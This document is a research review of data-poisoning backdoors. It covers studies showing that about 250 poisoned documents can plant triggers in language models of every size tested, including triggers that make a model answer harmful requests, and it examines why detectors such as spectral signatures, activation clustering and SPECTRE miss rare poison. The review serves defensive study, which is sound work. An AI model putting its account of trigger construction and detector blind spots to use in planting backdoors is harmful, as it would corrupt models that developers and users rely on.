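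The experiments used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, making eight set-ups in total. Each set-up was run with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data, with three random seeds for each number, which produced 72 models.

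Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. To test this, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack.

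The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training text this is, and how many such documents would make up 0.1%, the share that earlier work on poisoning language models assumed.

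| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If the fraction determined success, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest.

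The largest models also had the most clean data, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also ran experiments with a fixed model size. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had a similar ASR, whatever the fraction.

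They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same pattern.

A likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to counter what the model learns from the poisoned examples. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when Souly and colleagues packed many of them into the same training batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a batch combines its examples into one update. Further training on only clean data slowly lowered the ASR.

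### How far the 250-document result extends

The experiment tested three numbers of poisoned examples, so the reported figure of 250 means that the minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The requirement was "near-constant" across the four main model sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, while the amount of clean data varied about twentyfold. A requirement that grows very slowly with the dataset could appear constant over that range.

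Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply after pretraining. The figure of 250 poisoned examples also does not hold for every kind of model. The smaller vision transformers that Zhu and colleagues attacked did not learn the backdoor at a poison fraction of 1%, which is thousands of images on ImageNet.

Producing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on backdoors in models that act as agents, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. In one version of the attack on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the average attack success rate (ASR) on a single attempt ranged from 0.1% to 14.1%, depending on the stage of training. At the stage with the highest average,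 ASR ranged from 1.9% to 33.9% across the three seeds.

That poison fraction is almost 30 times the share that 250 documents made up of the 600-million-parameter model's training data. The gap makes it unsafe to assume that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour an attacker might want. It does not prove that complex behaviours need more poison, because the two studies use different models and measures of success.

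## Why a few poisoned examples are hard to find in training data

Some attacks succeed when only a small part of the training data is poisoned. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports that two of its attacks on CIFAR-10 could still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. For models that process program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 100% for every attack tested, even at a poison fraction of 1%. The classic data detectors look for a pattern that the poisoned examples form as a group, and this pattern is usually weaker when the group is smaller.

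### The direction of greatest variance

Tran and colleagues' method, spectral signatures, uses a network's activations, which are the numbers that one of its late layers computes for each image. For each class, the method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the images that lie furthest out along it. They also tried the method on raw images, but the signal there was too weak. Training amplifies the trigger in the activations because the trigger is a strong clue to the label.

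The method works well only if the direction of greatest variance roughly follows the line from the average clean image to the average poisoned one. This depends on how much variance the poison adds along that line.

Let *d* be the distance between the two averages and *e* the within-class fraction. The average of the whole class then lies at a distance *ed* from the clean average and (1 − *e*)*d* from the poisoned one. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives the added variance:

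(1 − *e*)(*ed*)² + *e*((1 − *e*)*d*)² = *e*(1 − *e*)*d*²

If a fraction *e* of the examples is poisoned and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance *d* apart, the poison adds *e*(1 − *e*)*d*² of variance on top of the natural variance within each group. That is 0.25*d*² at *e* = 50% and 0.0099*d*² at 1%, about 25 times less. Because the added variance grows with the square of the distance, the averages have to be about five times further apart at 1% to stand out equally.

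Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which their method is sure to work. It applies when *e* is below one half:

*d*² ≥ 6σ²/*e*

Here σ² is an upper limit on the natural variance of either group in any direction. The table shows both calculations for the within-class fractions that match BackdoorBench's five settings on CIFAR-10.

| Within-class fraction *e* | *e*(1 − *e*) | Distance that adds as much variance as at 50% | Distance that guarantees separation |
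|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 × | No guarantee |
| 33% | 0.22 | 1.1 × | 4.2σ |
| 9.1% | 0.083 | 1.7 × | 8.1σ |
| 4.8% | 0.045 | 2.3 × | 11σ |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 5.0 × | 24σ |

The distance needed for the guarantee grows faster because the definition of separation also becomes stricter. Separation requires a threshold that less than a share *e* of the clean images exceed and that all but a share *e* of the poisoned images exceed. When *e* is 1%, fewer than one clean image in a hundred can exceed the threshold. The method can succeed at much shorter distances than the guarantee requires, because the proof covers data of almost any shape and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise its constants.

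Their measurements for planes labelled as birds give an idea of the real sizes. The measurements presumably come from a test with 500 poisoned images, because this attack needed that many to work well. The clean birds have a variance of about 285 in their widest direction. The reported shift in the class average implies that the planes lie about 68 units from the birds, which adds a variance of about 384. The poison therefore determines the widest direction. With 50 planes at the same distance, it would add only about 46.

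Those 50 planes would still be easy to separate from the birds along that line, because 68 units is at least seven times the natural standard deviation there. But the method would probably score the images along a direction in which birds naturally differ from one another.

The distance *d* may also shrink as the poison fraction falls. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) plotted the activations for the Blended attack at poison fractions of 1% and 0.1%, and found the poisoned images less distinct at 0.1%. This is probably because a network learns a weaker response to a trigger that appears less often in training.

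The method can fail even with many poisoned examples if they are too close to the clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on clean-label attacks with 100 poisoned images in the target class. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images it flagged were poisoned. The poisoned images had activations close to those of the clean target images.

Natural variety in a class makes poisoned examples harder to detect in principle, but detection can still succeed. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with cars. Their method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs, though they tested only their usual poison levels of 5% and 10%.

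### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a clean speed-limit sign by its appearance, but it labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because of a sticker on it. The two images should therefore produce different activations.

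Activation clustering reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example, then splits each class into two clusters with k-means. K-means is a standard algorithm that looks for the split that minimises the squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters.

Putting the poisoned images in their own cluster reduces the average squared distance by *e*(1 − *e*)*d*², the same expression as before. Cutting the clean images in half across their widest direction reduces it by about 0.64 times the variance in that direction if the data follow a bell curve. For the birds above, that cut reduces it by about 181. Separating 500 planes reduces it by 384, so k-means isolates the planes. Separating 50 planes reduces it by only 46, so k-means splits the birds instead, perhaps into birds in flight and birds on the ground.

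These figures apply to k-means on unscaled activations. Chen and colleagues first use independent component analysis, which rescales the data and can make a faint group easier to separate. But standard versions keep only the directions in which the data varies most, so they may discard a faint poison signal before clustering.

Chen and colleagues argue that natural variation within a class should matter little, because training gives the network no reason to distinguish between members of the same class. To test this, they merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering separated clean from poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy. However, they poisoned roughly 10% to 33% of a class in their experiments, and with traffic signs they could not plant a working backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class. Their results therefore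 don't show whether the method works at 1%.

Since k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the defender also needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Relative size.** Poisoned classes split roughly in proportion to the poison, for example 15% to 85%. Clean classes usually split more evenly, though some split 30% to 70%. The defender treats a cluster as poisoned if it is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.
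- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as its clean version.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify that cluster. If the cluster is poisoned, the network should mostly assign its images to their original class. Chen and colleagues found this rule the most reliable.

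These rules help little if the split does not isolate the poison. Suppose 50 planes end up in a cluster with 2,450 birds. The cluster has a normal size, and the two clusters fit the data no better than those of a clean class. The new network also labels most of the cluster "bird", so none of the three rules flags the class.

### Examples the network learns first

Another way to find poisoned examples is to watch how quickly the network learns them. The loss of a training example measures how far the network's output is from the assigned label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and in every case the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the training data. The trigger alone predicts the label, while clean images require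 the network to learn many features.

This head start depends on how often the trigger appears during training. With batches of 100 images, a poison fraction of 10% puts about ten triggered images in each batch, while 0.1% puts one in every ten batches on average. In Li and colleagues' tests with BadNets, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly at 1% than at 5% or 10%. By the time the network has learned a rare trigger, many easy clean images, such as typical photographs of ships, may have an equally low loss.

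Ranking images by loss was an unreliable way to find poisoned ones, even at a poison fraction of 10%. After 20 epochs of ordinary training with BadNets on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. Li and colleagues therefore changed the training to push an image's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5. This keeps the loss of clean images near 0.5, but poisoned images are so easy to learn that their loss still drops further. With this change, all 500 of the lowest-loss images were poisoned.

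Li and colleagues' full method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss and later trains the network to unlearn them. They assume that the poison fraction is much larger than 1%. If an attacker poisons only 50 images in CIFAR-10, at least 450 of the 500 isolated images are clean.

Still, the slower fall in loss did not make the defence fail when the poison fraction was 1%, equal to the isolated share. The defence cut the ASR of BadNets from 99.5% to 3.0%, about the same as when 10% of the images were poisoned. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the isolated images were poisoned. They also did not test the defence at lower fractions, although four of their six attacks had an ASR close to 100% with only 0.5% of the images poisoned.

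### Settings that assume a poison fraction

Each of these detectors has a setting that depends on how much poison the defender expects, but in practice the defender may not know how much to expect. In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that a defender using their detector knows neither the poison fraction nor the target class.

| Method | What the defender sets | If there is less poison than expected | If there is more poison than expected |
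|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | An upper bound on the number of poisoned images | It deletes more clean images than necessary | Some poisoned images may exceed the quota and stay |
| Activation clustering, size rule | The largest share of a class that could be poisoned | The rule still works if the clusters separate the poison | A poisoned cluster can be too large to look suspicious |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The share of images to isolate | It isolates clean images too | Most of the poison stays in the training set |

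The spectral signatures method takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned images and deletes 1.5 times that number from each class. If the bound is too low, poison stays in the data. With a bound of 50, the method deletes 75 images from each class, so if the attacker poisoned 250 images in one class, at least 175 of them remain.

One reviewer of Tran and colleagues' NIPS 2018 paper was concerned that they had not tested whether the algorithm could wrongly flag clean outliers as poisoned. When the poison signal is faint, such outliers can take up the fixed number of examples the algorithm removes, leaving poisoned examples in the training data.

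Researchers know how many images they poisoned, and they often use this number to set how many images a detector removes. For example, *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) planted 15 poisoned images and had each detector remove about 22. This is a fair way to compare how well detectors rank images, but it overstates how well they would work for a defender who has to guess how many images are poisoned.

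### Amplifying a faint signal

Hayase and colleagues argue that the spectral signatures defense often fails because it compares images along a direction that doesn't separate the poisoned ones from the clean ones, even though another direction does. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the separating direction often had little variance, while the clean images varied widely in other directions.

Their detector, SPECTRE, tries to remove the effect of this natural variation. It estimates how the clean images vary and rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. In the bird example, whitening sets the natural variance along the line between birds and planes to 1. Then 50 planes at the same distance as before would add at least 0.5 to that variance. The total would be about 1.5, compared with about 1 in every other direction, so this direction would now be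 the widest.

The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so an estimate of the variation from all the images includes the variance that the poison adds. Whitening then shrinks the poison's direction too, leaving every direction with a variance of 1. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points that lie too far out for a bell curve and estimates the variation from the rest.

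Hayase and colleagues tested how much each part of this process contributes. The table shows how many of 125 poisoned images SPECTRE removed with and without whitening. The 125 images made up about 2.4% of the target class in attacks that change labels and 2.5% in clean-label attacks. The periodic attacks add a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

| Attack | No whitening | Whitening from all images | Whitening from robust estimate |
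|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One periodic pattern | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Two periodic patterns | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label, small perturbations | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Clean-label, generated images | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening is enough for the clean-label attacks, but the other three need the robust estimate.

SPECTRE also uses a different score after whitening, called quantum entropy (QUE), which takes all directions into account but gives more weight to those in which the images vary most. Scoring by distance from the centre in all directions can hide a weak signal that appears in only a few of them, and scoring along only the direction of greatest variation can miss poison that is spread over several. In one test with 62 poisoned images, QUE missed 5, while scoring by overall distance missed 22.

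These changes let SPECTRE find much smaller groups of poisoned images. In the one-pixel attack, it removed 30 of 31 poisoned images, which made up only 0.6% of the target class and 0.06% of the dataset. It removed none when there were 15, but the attack itself then had an ASR of only 0.1%.

### What SPECTRE still assumes

SPECTRE still needs a rough estimate of how many images are poisoned, both to find the clean variation and to decide how many images to remove. Hayase and colleagues found that the results did not depend much on removing exactly one and a half times the true number.

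The robust estimator's mathematical guarantee also holds only for bell-shaped clean data and very large samples. The required sample grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions divided by the square of the poisoned share. With 20 dimensions and 1% poison, this is about four million images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images, and the activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the guarantee does not explain SPECTRE's experimental success on this dataset. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later justified SPECTRE's filtering theoretically, but only in a simplified setting.

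To make the estimation feasible, SPECTRE first reduces the activations to the directions with the most variance, keeping at most about a hundred. Keeping too few can discard a faint poison signal, while keeping too many makes the estimate of the clean variation unreliable. One attack with 31 poisoned images required at least 85 directions, but a clean-label attack with 500 required no more than 55. SPECTRE therefore tries different numbers and keeps the one with the highest average QUE score. It chooses the target class in the same way. This picked the right class for every attack with an ASR above 33%, but it always picks exactly one class, even if the attacker targeted several or none.

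Whitening can amplify a difference between clean and poisoned images only if the network's activations contain one. An appendix to Hayase and colleagues' paper lists some clear failures of SPECTRE, although they describe it as successful in all the settings they tested. In one attack, each poisoned training image had one of three trigger pixels, and the test images had all three. SPECTRE removed only one of 125 dog images labelled as cats, and the attack success rate was 67% after retraining, compared with 53% without a defence. It removed none of 125 deer images labelled as cars. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer than the one they examined.

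Qi and colleagues see a general weakness in detectors that train a network normally and rely on it to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Their alternative, confusion training, also trains the network on a small set of clean images with random wrong labels that keep changing. This prevents the network from learning the normal features of each class, but the trigger still predicts the target label. The detector then flags the images whose labels the network can still predict. The defender needs some images known to be clean, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

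## Measured accuracy of data detectors at different poison fractions

Across poison fractions from 0.1% to 10%, rarer poison is harder to find in some tests but not in others. Some detectors find nearly all the poisoned images at 0.3% or less, and some do much worse at 10% than at 5%. Results at the same fraction also vary greatly between attacks.

### Confusion training at the lowest working fractions

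To make their main test hard, Qi and colleagues tried to use the smallest poison fraction that still gave each attack a high ASR. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.3%, or 150 images, for eight of the eleven attacks. SIG and ISSBA needed 2%, and WaNet needed 5%.

Their own method, confusion training, handles low poison fractions by increasing the proportion of poisoned images in the data. Each round also trains the network on known clean images with wrong labels that keep changing, and gives these images 19 times as much weight as the suspect data. The network soon predicts few labels correctly except those of poisoned images.

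The method then sorts all the training images by loss, keeps the half with the lowest loss, and trains a new network on those. It repeats this with 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100 of the original dataset. On CIFAR-10 the last round uses 500 images. If an attacker poisoned 50 images and all of them are still in the set, the poison fraction has risen from 0.1% to 10%. At the end, the method flags images only in classes whose activations look like a mixture of two groups. The procedure took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, about twice as long as spectral signatures.

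Qi and colleagues compared it with seven other data detectors. Four of these look for unusual activations: spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE, and SCAn, which tests whether a class contains one bell-shaped group or two. STRIP blends an image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same. SentiNet looks for a small region that controls the prediction. The frequency detector is a ready-made classifier that examines the image without using the backdoored network. In the table, an attack counts as detected if the method found more than 80% of its poisoned images, averaged over three runs.

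| Detector | Attacks detected, CIFAR-10 (of 11) | Attacks detected, GTSRB (of 9) | Images flagged in unpoisoned CIFAR-10 | Images flagged in unpoisoned GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 11 | 9 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| SPECTRE | 10 | 4 | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| SCAn | 8 | 5 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Frequency | 7 | 5 | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 5 | 5 | 15.0% | 39.1% |
| SentiNet | 5 | 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
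| STRIP | 5 | 3 | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| Activation clustering | 4 | 6 | 3.5% | 7.1% |

A low poison fraction can't be the only reason for the failures. All eight detectors found every BadNets image on CIFAR-10 at 0.3%. At the same fraction, spectral signatures found only 18% of the images poisoned with the Trojan attack, and activation clustering found none.

Decoys, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label, seem to affect detection a lot. Four of the attacks (WaNet, TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend) use them. On GTSRB, SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images in these four attacks, and only in these four, but on CIFAR-10 it found between 78% and 100% of them. Confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every attack on both datasets.

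In this comparison, spectral signatures and SPECTRE received the true amount of poison, which they used to decide how many images to delete, and confusion training received 2,000 clean images. With only 250 clean images, confusion training still detected at least 84% of the poisoned images for every attack on CIFAR-10, but its false positive rate reached 21% in the worst case.

Qi and colleagues also included seven defences that don't pick out poisoned images, so they compared all the methods by the attack success rate (ASR) of the final model. Confusion training kept the ASR below 5% every time, while each of the other 14 methods left it above 20% for at least one attack.

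In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 10% and compared confusion training with SPECTRE and SCAn. Confusion training found nearly all the poisoned images for most attacks across the range. Its true positive rate dropped somewhat at 0.1% for SIG, Dynamic, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, and also at high fractions for Adap-Patch. There are no results for ISSBA below 1% or for WaNet below 2%, because the attacks stop working at those fractions.

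### From 1% to 10%

Cognitive Distillation (Huang et al., 2023) examines images one at a time. It hides as much of each image as possible behind random noise without changing the network's output. Much of the frog must stay visible in a clean image of a frog, but a small piece of the trigger is enough in a poisoned image, so a small visible area is suspicious. The method doesn't need the poisoned images to form a noticeable group, but the network must have learned the trigger.

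Huang and colleagues tested detectors at a poison fraction of 5%, over 12 attacks and three datasets. The better of the two versions of their own detector had an average ROC AUC of 0.96 on the training data, followed by the frequency detector at 0.85. Spectral signatures came last at 0.64, which they attribute to the method not being given the target class.

The tests on CIFAR-10 used poison fractions of 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10%. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and the loss-based isolation from Anti-Backdoor Learning were all quite sensitive to the fraction, and STRIP was less sensitive. Cognitive Distillation did well at every fraction, though its performance dropped slightly above 5% for the Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet attacks. Most of the attacks still had a success rate of at least 90% at a poison fraction of 1%, so weak backdoors don't obviously explain the older methods'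 trouble.

The frequency detector was also fairly stable, as expected, since it gives an image the same score no matter how many other images the attacker poisoned.

Cognitive Distillation did worse in a later comparison. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it against their own detector, which uses dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). With enough dropout, the network's predictions change for most clean images, but it still gives poisoned ones the target label. PSBD measures how much the network's confidence in its original prediction decreases. It flags an image if the decrease is smaller than for three quarters of a set of known clean images, so the threshold allows a false positive rate of up to about 25%.

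The main results in *PSBD* use a poison fraction of 10%, and an appendix repeats the experiments at 5%. The averages below cover the six attacks whose fraction changed. They are recalculated from the individual results because the published averages include a seventh attack that stayed at 1%, and the published 5% averages for STRIP and SCAn don't match the individual results.

| Detector, CIFAR-10 | Poison found at 10% | Poison found at 5% | Clean images flagged at 10% | Clean images flagged at 5% |
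|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 99.6% | 97.1% | 12.8% | 14.7% |
| SCAn | 97.1% | 95.7% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 96.1% | 89.4% | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| SPECTRE | 95.2% | 99.2% | 45.0% | 47.4% |
| Scale-Up | 92.6% | 94.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| STRIP | 80.1% | 78.6% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 41.1% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 47.9% |

Scale-Up brightens an image several times over and checks whether the prediction survives.

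On CIFAR-10, three of the six methods compared with PSBD found more of the poison at a 5% poison fraction than at 10%, which contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that the other methods deteriorated significantly at 5%. Cognitive Distillation did decline, but only because the share of poison it found on WaNet fell from 86% to 43%. The claim holds up better for Cognitive Distillation on GTSRB, where its average over the same six attacks fell from 58% to 35%. PSBD barely changed on any of the three datasets.

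A poison fraction of 5% is not low, since poisoned images then make up a third of the target class on CIFAR-10. The only CIFAR-10 result at 1% is for the seventh attack, Adaptive-Blend. PSBD found 98% of its poisoned images, Cognitive Distillation 43%, STRIP 1% and SCAn none. But Adaptive-Blend is another attack with decoys, designed to evade detectors that rely on activations, so the low fraction may not explain the missed images.

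Wang and colleagues also use the label "5%", but for a much smaller amount of poison. Their detector, PiDAn, learns a weight for each example in a class from its activations, then tests whether two bell curves fit the weights better than one. This test produces an anomaly index, and a class with an index above 3 is marked as poisoned. In their usual ImageNet set-up, PiDAn flagged 88% to 100% of the poisoned classes, depending on the attack, and about 2% of the clean ones. Splitting the weights into two clusters then identified 95% to 97% of the poisoned images.

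At a poison fraction of 5%, probably about 40 images, PiDAn's index was about 2, so the detector missed the poisoned class. Above 10%, or about 80 images, the index was over 3 for every attack. A defender could lower the threshold to 2, but in the main ImageNet tests that raised the share of clean classes flagged from about 2% to 12–13%.

That limit is now mostly of historical interest. Confusion training found all the poisoned images in several CIFAR-10 attacks where they made up only about 3% of the target class. The datasets differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that small groups of poisoned images can be detected in at least some attacks. The early results for spectral signatures and activation clustering are similarly out of date, because later detectors have passed the limits of those two methods.

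### When most of a class is poisoned

In tests by Li and colleagues, spectral signatures detected 90% of the poisoned images at a poison fraction of 5%, but only 41% at 10%. The method removed about half the dataset in both cases, and removing half the images at random would have caught about 50% of the poisoned ones.

In Li and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet tests at a poison fraction of 10%, spectral signatures found about 48% of the poisoned images and SPECTRE found 52%, almost regardless of the attack. These rates are probably due to a limit on deletions rather than guessing. Li and colleagues took both methods from a public toolbox, and in the versions that Qi and colleagues describe, neither method deletes more than half of a class.

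A poison fraction of 10% on Tiny ImageNet is 10,000 images. If the attacker picks them at random, about 450 genuine images remain in the target class, which then has about 10,450 images. Deleting half of the class removes 5,225 images. If SPECTRE deleted only poisoned images, it would find 52.25% of them. If spectral signatures deleted all 450 genuine images first, it would find 47.75%. Both figures are within about a quarter of a percentage point of the reported ones, and the same calculation also matches the reported results at 5%.

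SPECTRE probably ranked the images in the target class correctly and appeared to fail only because of the limit on deletions. Spectral signatures probably ranked the genuine images as more suspicious than the poisoned ones, because genuine images are the outliers when 96% of a class is poisoned.

The same numbers appear for Label-Consistent, which is supposed to be a clean-label attack. A clean-label attack could poison at most 500 images in Tiny ImageNet, so this version must have put the target label on images from other classes too.

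### Image and caption models, from 0.01% to 10%

The widest range of fractions comes from *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which studies CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP's training data has no class labels, so methods that examine one class at a time don't apply. CLIP is also easy to poison. An attack that put a small patch on 0.01% of the training images, about 230 of the 2.3 million image and caption pairs from the web dataset CC3M, reached an ASR of 100%.

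They found that general-purpose outlier detection, which long predates backdoor research, works very well on such rare poison. They train the model on the suspect data, draw random batches of 2,048 examples, and look at each image's nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. Poisoned images are close to one another and far from everything else. At 0.01%, a batch rarely contains more than one poisoned image, so that image's nearest neighbours are all clean and far away.

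The study compares four scores based on the *k* nearest neighbours, with *k* normally set to 16. The simplest, *k*-distance, is the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour. SLOF compares that distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

SLOF = average over the *k* neighbours of (*k*-distance of the image / *k*-distance of the neighbour)

A SLOF value near 1 means the image is about as isolated as its neighbours. DAO refines SLOF to account for the local shape of the data. LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The table gives the ROC AUC of each score for the patch trigger.

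| Poison fraction | Average number of poisoned images in a batch | *k*-distance | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.012 |
| 10%, with *k* = 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

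The good results at low fractions extend to triggers other than the patch. At fractions of 0.1% or less, SLOF had an ROC AUC of at least 0.97 on these triggers when the image part of the model was a ResNet-50. It was less reliable with a vision transformer. Its lowest AUC there was 0.71, on a clean-label attack that worked only 19% of the time. With the ResNet-50, Anti-Backdoor Learning had AUCs from 0.28 to 0.64. Cognitive Distillation did well on every attack except the clean-label one, where it was no better than guessing.

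Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on the original CC3M, without adding any poison. Among the highest-ranked images were many similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These pictures appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers then used trigger inversion on their own CLIP model and recovered a pattern that worked as a trigger on 92% of ImageNet test images. The same procedure for an ordinary class, great white shark, gave patterns that worked only 45% and 13% of the time, so the cake seems to be an accidental backdoor.

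SLOF and DAO fail at a 10% poison fraction because they compare an image's isolation with that of its neighbours. A batch contains about 205 poisoned images, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can all be poisoned too. They are all about equally isolated, so the ratio between the image's isolation and theirs is close to 1. The *k*-distance does better because it doesn't make this comparison. Raising *k* to 256 makes the neighbourhood larger than the poisoned group, so it has to include distant clean examples, and all three scores recover.

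The number of neighbours doesn't fully explain these results, because SLOF is almost perfect at both 1% and 5%, even though poisoned images already outnumber the 16 neighbours at 1% and number about 102 at 5%. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues found that the *k*-distance of poisoned images shrank as the poison fraction rose, while that of clean images hardly changed. Perhaps at 5% the poisoned images are still spread out enough to stand out from the clean ones.

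LID fails in a different way, and at much lower poison fractions. A ROC AUC near 0 means that nearly every poisoned image scores lower than nearly every clean one, so the score still contains information. A lone poisoned image has all its neighbours at roughly the same large distance, so the number of neighbours jumps suddenly as the radius grows, and LID is high. Once other poisoned images fill the space nearby, the number grows more gradually and LID is low. A larger *k* doesn't fix this, because the neighbourhood then combines a tight group with a few distant points, which lowers LID further. Reversing the score would work at poison fractions of 1% and above but fail badly at 0.01%, and the defender doesn't know which case applies.

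Huang and colleagues regard a poison fraction of 10% as unrealistic for data collected from the web. They cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset costs about $10 and poisoning 0.1% about $10,000. They therefore keep *k* at 16, but say that 256 would also work, because accuracy was stable between the two in their tests at low fractions. For a defender who doesn't know the poison fraction, 256 looks like the safer choice. It still assumes a fraction of no more than 12.5%, because 256 neighbours are 12.5% of a batch and poisoned images could outnumber them again above that.

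## How the poison fraction changes whether a backdoor can be removed

For each poison fraction, BackdoorBench reports the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after a defence, not detection accuracy. A low remaining ASR may only mean that the backdoor was weak to begin with.

### Remaining ASR in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues plot the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after each defence for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, at all five poison fractions from 0.1% to 10%, and group the defences by the shape of their curves.

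| Defences | What they do | Remaining ASR as the poison fraction rises |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, D-BR, D-ST, DBD | Filter out suspicious images | Mostly rises |
| CLP | Removes neurons, judging them by their weights alone | Mostly rises |
| Fine-tuning, FP, NAD, Neural Cleanse | Train the model further on clean images | Rises, then falls sharply |
| ANP, I-BAU | Remove neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes (ANP) or unlearn adversarially altered images (I-BAU) | Fairly low throughout, except for a few attacks |
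| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Isolates the images with the lowest loss and unlearns them | Can be lower at high fractions |
| EP, BNP | Remove neurons with unusual activations | Varies with the attack |

Wu and colleagues suggest that filters miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. A filter that misses 5% of the poison leaves two or three images out of 50, but 250 out of 5,000. However, ASR without a defence also rises with the fraction for most attacks, so a filter that removed nothing would produce a similar curve. The rising curves therefore don't show that filters are worse at detecting poison at high fractions.

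Anti-Backdoor Learning worked better with more poison against the label-consistent attack (LC), the one case that Wu and colleagues describe in detail. At a poison fraction of 5%, none of the 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated were poisoned, although the training set contained 2,500 poisoned images. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a larger gap in loss between poisoned and clean images.

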